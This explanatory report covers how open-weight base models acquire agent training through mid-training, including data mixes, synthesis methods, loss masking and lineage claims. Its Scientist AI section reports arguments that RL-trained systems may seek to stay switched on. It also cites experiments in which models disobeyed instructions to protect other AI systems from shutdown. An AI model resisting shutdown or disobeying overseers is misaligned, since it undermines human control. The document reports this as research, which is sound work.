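# Agent training inherited from open-weight base models

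## How can a base model already be trained as an agent?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. An AI agent is such a model using tools to do a task. It might search the web, run a command or edit a file, then use the result to choose its next step. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the tools, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

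Few organisations train these models from scratch. Many others start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, and train it further for their own purposes. The legal-software company Harvey announced its Tenet model as "a Kimi K3 base" that it had post-trained for long legal tasks. Kimi is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Thomson Reuters argues in a technical report that a wide range of institutions can reach frontier performance by training open-weight models further. The organisation that trained and released the weights is called the upstream developer, and the one that trains them further and ships the result is called the downstream developer.

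Some base models have already had agent training when they are released, because the upstream developer included records of agents at work in the training data. The GLM-4.5 Team of Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University reported doing this in *GLM-4.5* (2025). A downstream developer who adds no agent training can therefore ship a partly agent-trained model, perhaps without knowing it.

### The stages of training

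Training text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built a web-research agent called AgentFounder at Alibaba, write the standard objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the tokens so far and $x_{t+1}$ is the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, it adds about 0.69 to the loss $\mathcal{L}$; if the probability was one in a hundred, it adds about 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the sum. The formula has no term for truth, usefulness, or the kind of text, so training on recipes makes the model better at continuing recipes, and training on logs of an agent fixing a bug makes it better at continuing those logs.

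Pre-training comes first and uses the most data. The corpus for GLM-4.5 included web pages, social media, books, papers and code repositories, and its developers used 23 trillion tokens across the stages of training. They cut the pre-training text into sequences of 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words of English. Such material contains very little agent data. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a 2026 paper from NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues attribute this partly to length, because the data that matters most for software agents doesn't fit in a sequence of that size. They also point out that pre-training usually scores the model on every token, so it is unclear how to handle text that a tool produced.

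Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but changes the data. *GLM-4.5* distinguishes the stage from pre-training by its "medium-size domain-specific datasets, including instruction data", and increased the sequence length from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens during the stage. "Medium-size" is relative, since Singhal and colleagues put mid-training at hundreds of billions of tokens in current coding models. When the data includes agent trajectories (records of an agent's task, reasoning, tool calls and results) or other text built to teach tool use, the stage is agentic mid-training. Developers use several names for it. Su and colleagues call theirs "agentic continual pre-training", though it also takes place between pre-training and post-training.

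Post-training turns the result into a product, usually in two steps, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning. In SFT, the model trains on example prompts paired with responses to imitate. The GLM-4.5 Team used a first round of SFT as a "cold start", to give the model enough basic chat, reasoning and tool use for reinforcement learning to improve on. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating example responses. A scoring rule grades the attempts, for example by whether a program passes its tests. The update then makes the choices in the better attempts more probable, so it can strengthen behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

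A base checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved before the developer's instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, often for others to build on. This definition doesn't specify whether the checkpoint comes before or after mid-training, and usage varies. Singhal and colleagues use "base model" for the checkpoint that goes into mid-training, while *GLM-4.5* uses it for the checkpoint that comes out, where SFT starts. Both usages are reasonable, but when a pipeline includes agentic mid-training, only the second kind of base model has been through it.

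### The same record in two stages

An agent trajectory is simpler than its name suggests. The one below is invented, but it has the same elements as an example from the GLM-4.5 Team, in which a model looks up the next day's weather in two cities.

| Part of the record | Text | Scored when the developer masks the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Will it rain tomorrow in the town where we hold the sales meeting? | No |
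| First tool call | find_event(name = "sales meeting", day = "tomorrow") | Yes |
| Result | Sales meeting, 10:00, Ghent office | No |
| Reasoning and second tool call | The meeting is in Ghent, so I need the forecast for Ghent. get_weather(city = "Ghent", day = "tomorrow") | Yes |
| Result | Rain from 09:00, 12 °C | No |
| Answer | Yes. The forecast for Ghent has rain from nine, an hour before the meeting. | Yes |

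The training program processes each record as one long string of tokens. In the fourth row, the request doesn't mention Ghent, so when the reasoning first reaches the town's name, the model can give "Ghent" a high probability only by carrying it over from the result of the first call. Lowering the loss on a million records like this makes the model better at issuing a call, reading the result and using it in the next call. Plain next-token prediction is therefore enough to teach a good part of what an agent does.

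The last column of the table concerns loss masking. A developer may not want the model to practise writing weather reports that ought to come from a weather service. So each token gets a weight $m$, equal to 1 where the model should learn to produce the text and 0 where it should only read it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{m} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_{t+1} \log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

This is the pre-training objective when every $m$ is 1, and the usual SFT objective when $m$ is 1 only on the model's own turns. Mid-training can use either one. Singhal and colleagues put their mid-training trajectories into the model's chat format and train only on the assistant's turns, including tool calls, just as they do in SFT. Both stages therefore compute the same kind of loss on any single trajectory. Su and colleagues instead describe their agentic stage as following the same next-token equation as pre-training.

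Records also move between the stages. NVIDIA used the best trajectories for SFT and the rest for mid-training, including trajectories from older teacher models and tasks that didn't suit post-training. The AgentFounder team collected trajectories that post-training had discarded, along with search results that earlier agents had retrieved. So whether a record becomes "mid-training data" or "SFT data" may depend on a quality filter. One model's base checkpoint can also have been trained on the output of an earlier, fully post-trained model.

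Mid-training and SFT do differ in how much agent data they use and what they mix it with. Singhal and colleagues limit agent trajectories to between 10 and 15 per cent of their mid-training mix, partly because, they say, a mix made mostly of trajectories would amount to a much longer SFT. A small share of trajectories among billions of tokens of ordinary code may well affect a model differently from a concentrated set at the end of training, even where the loss is the same. But to know what a model learned, a developer has to find out what text it saw, how much of it and which tokens counted towards the loss, and the name of the training stage doesn't specify any of these.

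It is also not always clear what counts as "agent data". Most of the NVIDIA mix is natural software data, consisting of repositories, pull requests, commit histories and build logs from ordinary software development. This data helps a coding agent but doesn't record an agent at work. Part of AgentFounder's data is harder to classify. Su and colleagues had a language model write an analysis of a question and the first tool call, but never ran the call. Without a tool result, the record is not a full trajectory, but it is still text built to teach tool use. A developer who said only that a base model had seen "no agent trajectories" could be leaving out a lot of this kind of data.

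### Two routes of inheritance

A downstream developer can inherit agent training in two ways, and the difference lies in what the upstream developer chose to publish.

A downstream developer who starts from a base checkpoint inherits the pre-training and any mid-training done before the checkpoint was saved, and does the rest of the training themselves. The AgentFounder team did this with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. If the mid-training was agentic, the new model starts with some training in tool use, but without the upstream developer's SFT and reinforcement learning.

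Some releases include only post-trained weights, with no earlier checkpoint. Anyone who builds on one of these starts from weights already shaped by mid-training, training on example responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks the upstream developer chose. Further training can still change how the model behaves.

The second inheritance, agent post-training, is larger but often easier to see, because developers advertise it as a selling point. The GLM-4.5 Team, for example, names agents as one of the three domains in which it trained specialist models before merging them. Mid-training gets less attention. Singhal and colleagues complain that technical reports describe it at a high level and rarely explain how developers built, filtered or weighted the data. A downstream developer who starts from a base checkpoint may therefore inherit less agent training and know less about it.

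In a product announcement, "base" may mean either a checkpoint saved before post-training or whatever weights the company started with. The downstream developer may also add its own mid-training stage, as Cursor did for its coding model Composer 2, so that the finished model has been mid-trained by two organisations.

### Who would want a model that is not agent-trained

Some of the reasons are commercial. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI, and quotes an industry paper that attributes a new coverage problem to the spread of agents. A vendor in that market has something to gain from saying that its product is not an agent. Experimenters have a different reason. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained the same checkpoint with and without agent trajectories to find out what the trajectories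 contribute. If the checkpoint had already been trained on many trajectories, the run without them would have been a poor control.

The most developed case comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. Bengio and his colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. They therefore want to keep the intelligence, narrow the affordances and remove the goals.

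The argument against the usual training has two parts. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a system for results, but no one can specify the wanted results exactly. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system trained this way may come to seek both. The second part concerns imitation and applies more directly to base models. People write text in pursuit of goals, and a network that learns to continue their text also learns to continue the pursuit. On this view, even a base checkpoint trained on no agent trajectories is suspect. Training on agent trajectories would presumably make it worse, since they consist of goal pursuit throughout.

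When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Bengio on its podcast in April 2026, the host was surprised that he put so much weight on pre-training, given how hard companies work to make their models into agents. Bengio cited "peer-preservation" experiments, in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this behaviour hard to explain by reward and easy to explain by imitation of people. This is some evidence against reward being the only source of unintended goals, but it doesn't show how much comes from pre-training.

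The proposed replacement is a network that Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, calls the Predictor. It takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05. Two features are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, LawZero rewrites the training data so that nearly everything people have said appears as a report that someone said it, and the Predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. Second, no training signal may depend on how the Predictor's answers affect the world.

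Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause serious harm with more than a set probability even behind its own safety check:

$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \leq C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}$$

The left side is the probability that the Predictor $Q$ is dangerous at training step $t$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, among untrained networks drawn from the starting distribution. $C_{\text{bad}}$ measures how far training can raise that share. The paper argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ stays small because no signal steers training towards such errors. The bound is only as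 reliable as these two plausibility arguments.

The starting distribution matters most for anyone building on open weights. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls a randomly initialised network a "non-agentic starting point" because it has neither the intelligence nor the coherent goals that agency requires. A downloaded checkpoint can't be assumed to be one, because its weights already encode patterns from trillions of tokens produced by people, and possibly agents, pursuing goals. Starting from a checkpoint also breaks the rule that the Predictor trains only on the rewritten data. Bengio and colleagues therefore specify that the Predictor is "not initialized from a pre-trained LLM", though they allow that experiments with one could serve as evidence for the method.

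LawZero plans such experiments. The 2025 paper already set out a short-term plan to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates the harm in an agent's proposed action, and a long-term plan to train a model from scratch. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported at the launch that LawZero would start with open-source models. Rob Wiblin's summary of the April 2026 interview describes two current tracks, one that trains small models from scratch and another that fine-tunes open-weight models but "loses the mathematical guarantees". In July, Patriquin found that LawZero's immediate aim was a guardrail it can attach to other companies' models.

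Even the organisation with the strongest reason to avoid inherited agency expects to work with inherited weights for a while, and it openly acknowledges the drawbacks. Its choice of checkpoint still matters, because a guardrail built on agent-trained weights loses some of the independence from agents that is supposed to be its advantage.

### The objection that predictors become agents anyway

A sceptic can grant all of this and doubt that it makes a practical difference. Suppose someone has a perfectly disinterested Predictor and a goal. For each action $a$ on a list, they ask how probable the goal would be if that action were taken, and choose

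$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \, Q(\text{goal reached} \mid \text{situation},\ \text{do}(a))$$

A few lines of code carry out the chosen action, add the outcome to the description of the situation, and query the model again. This loop makes the system an agent, even though the model was never trained on trajectories.

The host of 80,000 Hours raised this as a known criticism of the plan, and Bengio did not dispute it. He conceded that the world is demanding and building agents, and said that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is to build an agent out of the Predictor by asking it questions of this sort. The 2025 paper had already listed the risk that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, "intentionally or inadvertently". Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about ordinary language models. A model that only models the distribution of human text has no goals as a predictor,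 but scaffolding, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can easily give it some.

Bengio answers that it matters where the goals are. In the agent he has in mind, they are written in code that people can read and audit, and the same network proposes actions and judges their harm. Its developers can train it not to exploit cases where its judgement is uncertain. Whether this would work is an open question. Bengio and colleagues claim their guarantee only for the Predictor and put the safety of agents built on it outside the paper's scope.

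The sceptics seem to be right that leaving agent data out of training does not stop anyone from running the model as an agent, and Bengio more or less agrees. His worry is that the model may bring goals to the job that nobody asked for, and leaving out agent data may still affect that. Training history therefore matters to someone who fears hidden goals, but it reveals little about what a system can do once it has tools, and testing is a better way to find out.

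### Three claims that sound alike

"This model is not agent-trained" can mean at least three things, and a developer may be justified in claiming only one of them.

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight base model on pairs of contracts and summaries can truthfully say "We did no agent training ourselves," regardless of how the base model was trained. The company can check this claim against its own records.

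The lineage claim is "No stage of this model's training, ours or upstream, used agent data." A laboratory that trains a small model from random weights, on a corpus it has searched for agent records, could make this claim. A company that downloaded its base model has to rely on the upstream developer's account. Read strictly, the claim is hard to meet even for ordinary pre-training, which Singhal and colleagues describe as having "almost no" agent interactions, implying that there are some.

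The capability claim is "This model cannot carry out long tasks on its own to a useful standard." A developer might say this of a small model that loses track of the task after three tool calls. The claim is about behaviour, so the evidence has to come from tests, and the results depend on the harness and on what the user counts as useful.

| Invented case | Own-training claim | Lineage claim | Capability claim |
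|---|---|---|---|
| A company fine-tunes a base that had agentic mid-training on contract summaries; in a harness the model still finishes long tasks | True | False | False |
| The same company does this with a much smaller base, and the model loses its way after a few calls | True | False | True |
| A laboratory trains a predictor from scratch without agent data, then runs it in a loop that picks actions well | True | True | False |
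| A start-up trains a tiny model on thousands of trajectories, and it still fails | False | False | True |

The lineage claim covers the developer's own work as well as everything upstream, so if it is true, the own-training claim is true too. The first two rows show that the own-training claim can be true when the lineage claim is false. The capability claim is logically independent of both, because a model can be good at agent tasks without agent training, or bad at them despite it.

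The company in the first row is telling the truth about its own work when it says "we did no agent training," but a customer who hears this may well conclude that the model can't act on its own.

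## How is agent data made and mixed into mid-training?

The fullest public account of agentic mid-training is the recipe that NVIDIA published in October 2026, in which Singhal and colleagues give the size, filters and weight of every data source. In their longest run they trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on about 500 billion tokens, blended like this:

| Source | Contents | Unique tokens | Share of blend | Tokens seen | Passes through the source |
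|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | Code changes with the surrounding code and discussion | 216.9B | 40.8% | 205.2B | 0.95 |
| Repositories | Whole codebases, with connected files placed together | 104.1B | 20.0% | 100.7B | 0.97 |
| Agent traces | Trajectories of agents using tools | 39.4B | 10.0% | 50.3B | 1.28 |
| Diff data | Edits across several files, and the histories of single files | 16.0B | 3.0% | 15.1B | 0.95 |
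| Build and system logs | Output from software builds, tests and servers | 6.5B | 1.2% | 6.1B | 0.95 |
| Pre-training replay | Text from the original pre-training mix | about 2,000B | 20.0% | 100.7B | 0.05 |
| Long-context data | Long documents | 67.4B | 5.0% | 25.2B | 0.37 |

About 65 per cent of this is natural software data. The largest part is pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, often linked to an "issue" that reports the problem. NVIDIA collected 12.1 million of them from public GitHub repositories and formatted each one so that the model reads the list of files and the relevant code before it predicts the change. The replayed pre-training text keeps the model from losing too much of what it already knew. Singhal and colleagues also tried 40 per cent replay and saw no clear benefit over 20 per cent.

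Agent traces, or agent trajectories, are the only source the model trained on more than once. Millions of pull requests already exist, but someone has to generate each trajectory, which uses computing time and often requires paying for search engines and other services. Much of the research on agentic mid-training is therefore about producing trajectories with less computing time and money.

### Running agents on real tasks

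The direct method is to give an existing agent a task and record what happens. A software agent usually works in a container, an isolated environment holding one version of a codebase and everything needed to run it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), the technical report for an open-weight model from IQuest Research, describes more than one million containerised tasks built from code repositories. The developers ran an agent on each task and kept the valid and complete trajectories for mid-training. They used existing trajectories as a guide to realistic behaviour and pre-training documents to widen the range of topics.

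*daVinci-Dev* (2026) turned pull requests into tasks, each with the code as it stood before the change and the project's own tests. Zhipu's GLM-4.6 model then attempted each task up to four times. The resulting dataset has about 74,000 trajectories (3.1 billion tokens), only a quarter of which passed all the tests.

The same project's developers also made a cheaper substitute for real agent runs by rearranging millions of pull requests into the order an agent might have followed, with the issue first, then the relevant files, then the edits. A language model summarized each change and expanded terse commit messages to stand in for an agent's reasoning. This yielded 68.6 billion tokens, 22 times as many as the real runs. These records fall somewhere between natural software data and agent trajectories, because no agent did the work but their structure is meant to teach a model to behave like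 one.

NVIDIA's corpus contains over one million trajectories, about 500,000 distinct requests and 30 million tool calls. The average trajectory has roughly 30 calls and a little under 40,000 tokens, but lengths vary a lot. In an early snapshot of 859,176 trajectories, 17 per cent had only one assistant turn and about a third had more than 20. The tasks cover software engineering, work in a terminal, web search and general tool use.

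The traces also come from more than ten harnesses, including OpenHands, Codex and Claude Code, because training on traces from one harness transfers poorly to others. Each harness has its own instructions and names for similar tools. In the snapshot, for example, agents ran shell commands through tools called "bash", "execute_bash" and "shell".

A harness's name doesn't identify the model that ran inside it, but the model is known for one part of NVIDIA's corpus, the SWE-Zero and SWE-Hero trajectories. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) names Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B as the "teacher", the model whose behaviour the data records. A Nemotron model mid-trained on this blend therefore learns partly from another company's agent. The AI search company Perplexity contributed a further small portion of the corpus.

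### Generating a first step without running any tool

For web research, Su and colleagues judged it too expensive to run a full agent on every question. Most of their AgentFounder data comes from two methods that make no new tool calls.

The first method, first-order action synthesis, starts with facts sorted by the person, place or thing they concern. One example uses three news items about Paris. The first gives the number of visitors to the Louvre in 2024, the second describes a bedbug outbreak in 2023, and the third lists aircraft orders at the 2025 Paris Air Show, where Riyadh Air made 25 firm orders and took 25 options. A language model combines the three into a question about which buyer placed equal numbers of firm orders and options at an aerospace fair. The only clues to which fair it was are the host city's pyramid-fronted museum and its trouble with a "citywide nuisance". The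 answer is Riyadh Air.

A language model then writes an analysis of the question and a first action. Here it might reason that the museum is the Louvre, so the fair must be the Paris Air Show, and call a search tool with "Paris Air Show 2025 firm orders options". The record ends with this call, which is never run.

The team stopped so early because, in its data, the quality of the first step correlated strongly with whether an agent finished the task. A first step can also be checked without running it. A second model sees the facts behind the question and judges whether the proposed action would probably find them. Before this check, about half of the generated samples were faulty. The check removed 43.5 per cent of all samples, but 18 per cent of those left for training were still faulty.

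Su and colleagues wrote several questions in different styles from the same facts, with one analysis for each, because asking for several analyses of the same question gave samples that were too similar and repeated the question's text. They also made a variant for the end of a task, when an agent has its information and must reach an answer. The model first answers from memory, then receives the relevant facts and corrects itself, again without tools.

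### Rewriting old trajectories as choices

The second AgentFounder method, higher-order action synthesis, starts from trajectories that earlier agents produced. Suppose an earlier agent began the Riyadh Air question by searching for orders at the air show. A language model reads the trajectory up to that point and proposes other steps the agent could have taken, such as looking up museum attendance or opening the manufacturer's press page. A program shuffles these together with the original step and numbers them. If the original step is number 2, the training text lists the options and continues with "I will choose option 2", followed by the real search results from that step. The process repeats at every later step. The text ends with a verdict on the whole run, either "My decision is Correct" or "My decision is Incorrect".

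If a trajectory has $K$ steps and the model invents $N$ alternatives for each, the rewritten version contains $(N+1) \times K$ possible actions. A ten-step trajectory with three alternatives per step becomes a text with 40 possible actions, 30 of which were never executed.

This method is meant to use failed runs. Ordinary SFT on a failed trajectory teaches the model to repeat the failure, and it is hard to identify the step that went wrong. Rewriting labels only the final outcome, so the faulty step doesn't have to be identified. But the choice at each step in the rewritten text is always the one the old agent made, even in failed runs, and the verdict comes only after the last step. A model trained on this text gets plenty of practice weighing options but no direct evidence that any untried option was better. In Su and colleagues' own comparison, adding this data to the first-step data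 gave mixed results.

AgentFounder was trained in two stages. The first used about 200 billion tokens, mostly first-step data and short rewritten trajectories, in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. The second used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data, mainly longer rewritten trajectories, in sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. The 300 billion total is six times the number of trace tokens in NVIDIA's run, but it includes general reasoning text, and many of the agent records contain only one step.

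### Turning ordinary text into trajectories

Many web pages contain instructions for doing things, and a language model can rewrite those instructions as examples of an agent carrying out the task. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled about 250,000 passages of web text and found that around 14 per cent described a procedure with several steps, such as how to claim back hospital costs.

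A model first extracts the workflow from a page like that, which might be to check the policy, submit the receipts and follow up the claim. It then invents a tool for each step and specifies the inputs the tool accepts. Next, GLM-4.6 writes the whole conversation in one go, including the patient's requests, the agent's tool calls and the invented tools' results. A further pass makes the conversation harder, with vaguer requests and longer chains of calls. Finally, a program checks that each call matches a defined tool, and a second model checks that the agent took every value in its calls from the conversation.

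Xu and colleagues tested 10,000 of these trajectories in SFT, not in mid-training. But several of them work at Meituan, a Chinese technology company that has used the same kind of data in mid-training. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining trajectories made from text with others made in executable environments "to guarantee logical correctness and execution consistency". The executable environments make up for a weakness of the text-based method, in which a language model invents both the tool and its output, so the tool can fail only in ways the model generates.

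Jiang, Wang and colleagues (*MidTool*, 2026) combine text-based synthesis with real tool descriptions. Working at the data company Snowflake, they built a corpus of 20.3 billion tokens and used it to mid-train two small Qwen base models. The corpus is 42 per cent web pages and material made from them, 26 per cent code, 23 per cent PDFs and 9 per cent what they call native agentic trajectories.

One training sample is built from an outdated web guide to installing OpenVPN, a program for private network connections. The sample begins with the guide, followed by a question about which line to add to a configuration file and the answer. It then includes a trajectory in which a user asks for the same setup and an assistant carries it out by calling tools that run commands and write files. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model wrote the synthetic parts of samples like this one.

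For the native trajectories, Jiang and colleagues started from real programming interfaces and from published "skills" for connecting models to tools. They used OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to write conversations based on them, and discarded any that broke a tool's rules. They also added recordings of agents in simulated environments and a filtered set of traces from an agent dataset released by NVIDIA.

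The 9 per cent understates how much of MidTool was built to teach tool use. The web, PDF and code portions contain 10.8 billion tokens of original source text and 7.7 billion tokens of questions, answers and trajectories generated from it. The generated text and the 1.8 billion tokens of native trajectories together make up 9.5 billion tokens, or 47 per cent of the corpus. A developer could defensibly give either figure as the share of "agent data" in the mix.

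The 8-billion-parameter version of MidTool is also available as a base checkpoint. Its model card describes it as "a base model with a stronger tool-use prior" and recommends it as a starting point for SFT and reinforcement learning.

### What post-training leaves over

Post-training produces far more trajectories than it uses. For SFT, a developer generates many runs and keeps the best, and reinforcement learning generates batches of attempts that are usually used for a single update. Mid-training needs large amounts of agent text and can use lower-quality examples, so the rejected runs are a source that takes little extra compute.

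NVIDIA and the AgentFounder team both use this surplus. The AgentFounder team takes facts from it as well as trajectories. The team adds the search results that agents retrieved during reinforcement learning to the store it uses to write new questions, so a run with useless reasoning can still contribute the web pages it found.

This creates a loop between model generations. A new base checkpoint has learned to predict the output of models trained with reinforcement learning, even though it has had none itself. It can pick up whatever shows in the text, such as how those agents split up a task, when they check their work and how they react to an error. Bad habits can presumably pass down the same way, unless filtering removes them.

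The loop also involves several companies. MidTool's 8-billion-parameter checkpoint started as an Alibaba base model, which Snowflake's team then trained on text written by Alibaba and OpenAI models and on traces released by NVIDIA. A developer who builds on the checkpoint inherits something from all of these, so calling it "Qwen-based" would be accurate but very incomplete.

### Filtering

NVIDIA filters its traces mainly to remove shortcuts and broken interactions. An agent fixing an old bug may find the official fix in the repository's later history or online, and a model trained on that run would learn to search for answers instead of solving the problem. Singhal and colleagues remove such runs, along with unfinished trajectories, malformed tool calls and loops where the agent keeps inspecting the same files. They also exclude material that overlaps with their main benchmarks and redact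 passwords and other secrets.

In the early snapshot, these filters removed only 8,935 trajectories, about 1 per cent, and most of those were unfinished. None of the listed filters removes a run simply because the agent failed at its task. *daVinci-Dev* deliberately keeps failed runs, arguing that they contain real error messages and debugging attempts that successful runs may lack. It still favours passing runs, repeating them three times in the mid-training mix and then using them again for SFT. The repetition brings the 3.1 billion tokens of real runs to an effective 4.5 billion.

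In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) filter more closely. They reject runs with too much repetition or too many low-value actions, but consider recovery from an error worth keeping. Their trajectories come from real workplace and software tasks, so they also replace names and other identifying details with consistent substitutes. If an agent looked up a customer in one step and emailed them in the next, both steps refer to the same invented person.

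### Formatting and masking

Most of NVIDIA's blend, including log files, stays in its natural format. Singhal and colleagues convert each agent trace, however, to the Nemotron chat template, a fixed layout with special markers showing where text from the user, the assistant and the tools begins and ends. They keep the harness's original instructions and tool definitions in the record. The model therefore sees these markers around billions of tokens of agent text before SFT starts.

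Other teams use different layouts. *IQuest-Q1* keeps only selected markers in mid-training, including those for reasoning and tool calls, while Jiang and colleagues use a plain chat layout with no special markers. The layout is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has had agentic mid-training.

The next decision is which tokens to mask from the training loss. NVIDIA masks the tool outputs, but some researchers prefer to include them. A model that can predict the result of a command has learned something about how computers behave, which might help it choose commands.

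Singhal and colleagues tested both versions on the smaller Nemotron model, with 100 billion tokens of mid-training and identical SFT afterwards. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, the model trained on tool outputs solved 27.5 per cent, and the model given them only as context solved 37.8 per cent. They attribute the difference to tool outputs often being long and noisy, with file dumps and test logs that may take up capacity the model needs to learn the agent's own actions.

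Peng and colleagues got a different result when they mid-trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on raw trajectories with and without masking. The masked version did slightly worse on six of seven benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified the two were almost equal, at 53.2 per cent with masking and 53.6 per cent without. The two experiments differ in model, data and fine-tuning, so they don't directly contradict each other. Peng and colleagues had also cleaned up the content and formatting of the tool outputs before training, which could explain much of the difference in results because it would have removed some of the noise that NVIDIA blames. Masking may matter most to developers who use their traces without cleaning them.

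*IQuest-Q1* masks token by token rather than by conversation turn, so it can score selected parts of a turn and leave out the rest. NVIDIA similarly masks hashes, timestamps and repeated delimiters in its natural data, since there is no point in teaching a model to guess them.

Peng and colleagues' preferred method goes further by turning trajectories into questions and answers about what happened in them. From a run in which an agent edited a file many times, they might ask what the file contained after a particular edit, or which edit removed a given line. The model trains on the history, the question and the answer, all unmasked. Their mix has 10 billion tokens of this material and 30 billion tokens of ordinary background text. Someone looking through the dataset might mistake these records for reading comprehension tests, even though they come from agent runs and are meant to produce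 better agents.

### How much agent text the model sees

NVIDIA caps traces at 10 to 15 per cent because too much SFT-like data can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues cite other studies for this and report seeing the same effect in their own training. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning works by comparing a model's attempts at the same task, and there is little to compare if long imitation has made them nearly identical. The paper's own experiments compare a blend with traces to one without them and don't test larger shares, so the cap relies on this evidence about long SFT.

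Although traces made up only ten per cent of the training run, they amounted to 50.3 billion tokens, or 1.28 passes over 39.4 billion unique tokens. The table compares this with several fine-tuning datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | NVIDIA's trace tokens in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, a public set of coding-agent trajectories | 0.11B | About 460 times as many |
| Passing runs used for SFT in *daVinci-Dev* | 0.7B | About 70 times as many |
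| NVIDIA's short SFT | 33B | About one and a half times as many |
| NVIDIA's full SFT | 100B | About half as many |

A downstream developer's fine-tune is likely to be closer to the top of this table than to the bottom. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on 20,000 contract-summary pairs of 5,000 tokens each uses 0.1 billion tokens. If the base model came from a run like NVIDIA's, it would have been trained on about 500 times that much agent text before its release.

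The comparison is rough because the 50.3 billion tokens include tool outputs that the model only received as input, so it was trained to generate far fewer tokens than that, and a small fine-tune may go through its data several times. The last data a model is trained on can also affect its behaviour more than the token counts suggest. In this stage, however, NVIDIA's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was two and a half times the peak rate in its SFT.

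The amount of agent data in mid-training is likely to grow. Singhal and colleagues have expanded their trace corpus to about 90 billion tokens, enough to make up 10 per cent of a 900-billion-token run without repeating data. They also plan to move more post-training data, including reasoning and chat, into mid-training.

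## Which open-weight developers say their base models contain agent data?

Zhipu, Meituan, Alibaba's Qwen team and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence have each published an account of preparing an open-weight model for agent work during mid-training. Zhipu, Meituan and the university say explicitly that they used agent trajectories, while the Qwen team is less explicit. All four are vague about the total amount of agent data. Most also do not state clearly whether the released weights date from before or after the agent data was added.

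### Where the agent data goes in

The GLM-4.5 Team added agent data in the last stage of mid-training, "Long-context & Agent Training", which used sequences of 128,000 tokens. The earlier stages covered code from whole repositories, in sequences of 32,000 tokens, and then synthetic reasoning about maths, science and programming contests. *GLM-4.5* describes the agent data from mid-training in one sentence: "Large-scale synthetic agent trajectories are also incorporated at this stage." The team doesn't specify there which model produced the trajectories, which tools they involve or how Zhipu filtered them. It describes the agent data for supervised fine-tuning in much more detail, with four steps that run from collecting real tool interfaces to filtering for quality, so a reader could easily assume that the model's agent training started with fine-tuning.

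Zhipu scaled up this design for its next model. According to *GLM-5* (2026), pre-training used 27 trillion tokens. Mid-training then had three stages: 1 trillion tokens at a sequence length of 32,000, 500 billion at 128,000 and 50 billion at 200,000. In the later stages, Zhipu "up-sampled" long documents and synthetic agent trajectories, giving them a larger share of the mix. This wording leaves open whether the first stage also included some trajectories.

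*GLM-5* reports that the filters for maths and science text in pre-training "strictly avoid the use of synthetic, AI-generated, or template-based data". This exclusion covers only that part of pre-training, and the synthetic trajectories were added later.

Meituan gives the clearest reason for adding agent data before post-training. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* says that a raw model is "largely unfamiliar with agentic interaction dynamics", which makes reinforcement learning inefficient. If the model never completes a valid series of tool calls, there are no successful attempts to reinforce. Meituan therefore added agent trajectories to its earlier mid-training recipe. The mid-training stage had 500 billion tokens at sequence lengths of 32,000 and 128,000, and another 40 billion at 256,000.

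Some of these trajectories come from small Python programs that imitate real services. Meituan's developers map which tools need another tool's output, then sample a path through the map. In a hotel system, the path might go from a search to a room number to a booking. They derive instructions from the path for a simulated user who wants that booking, and run the code to check that the database ends up in the right state. They make trajectories generated from text harder by hiding some of the details a tool needs, so the agent has to find them. They also give a model several candidate actions at a step and have it reason about which to choose, much as the AgentFounder team did.

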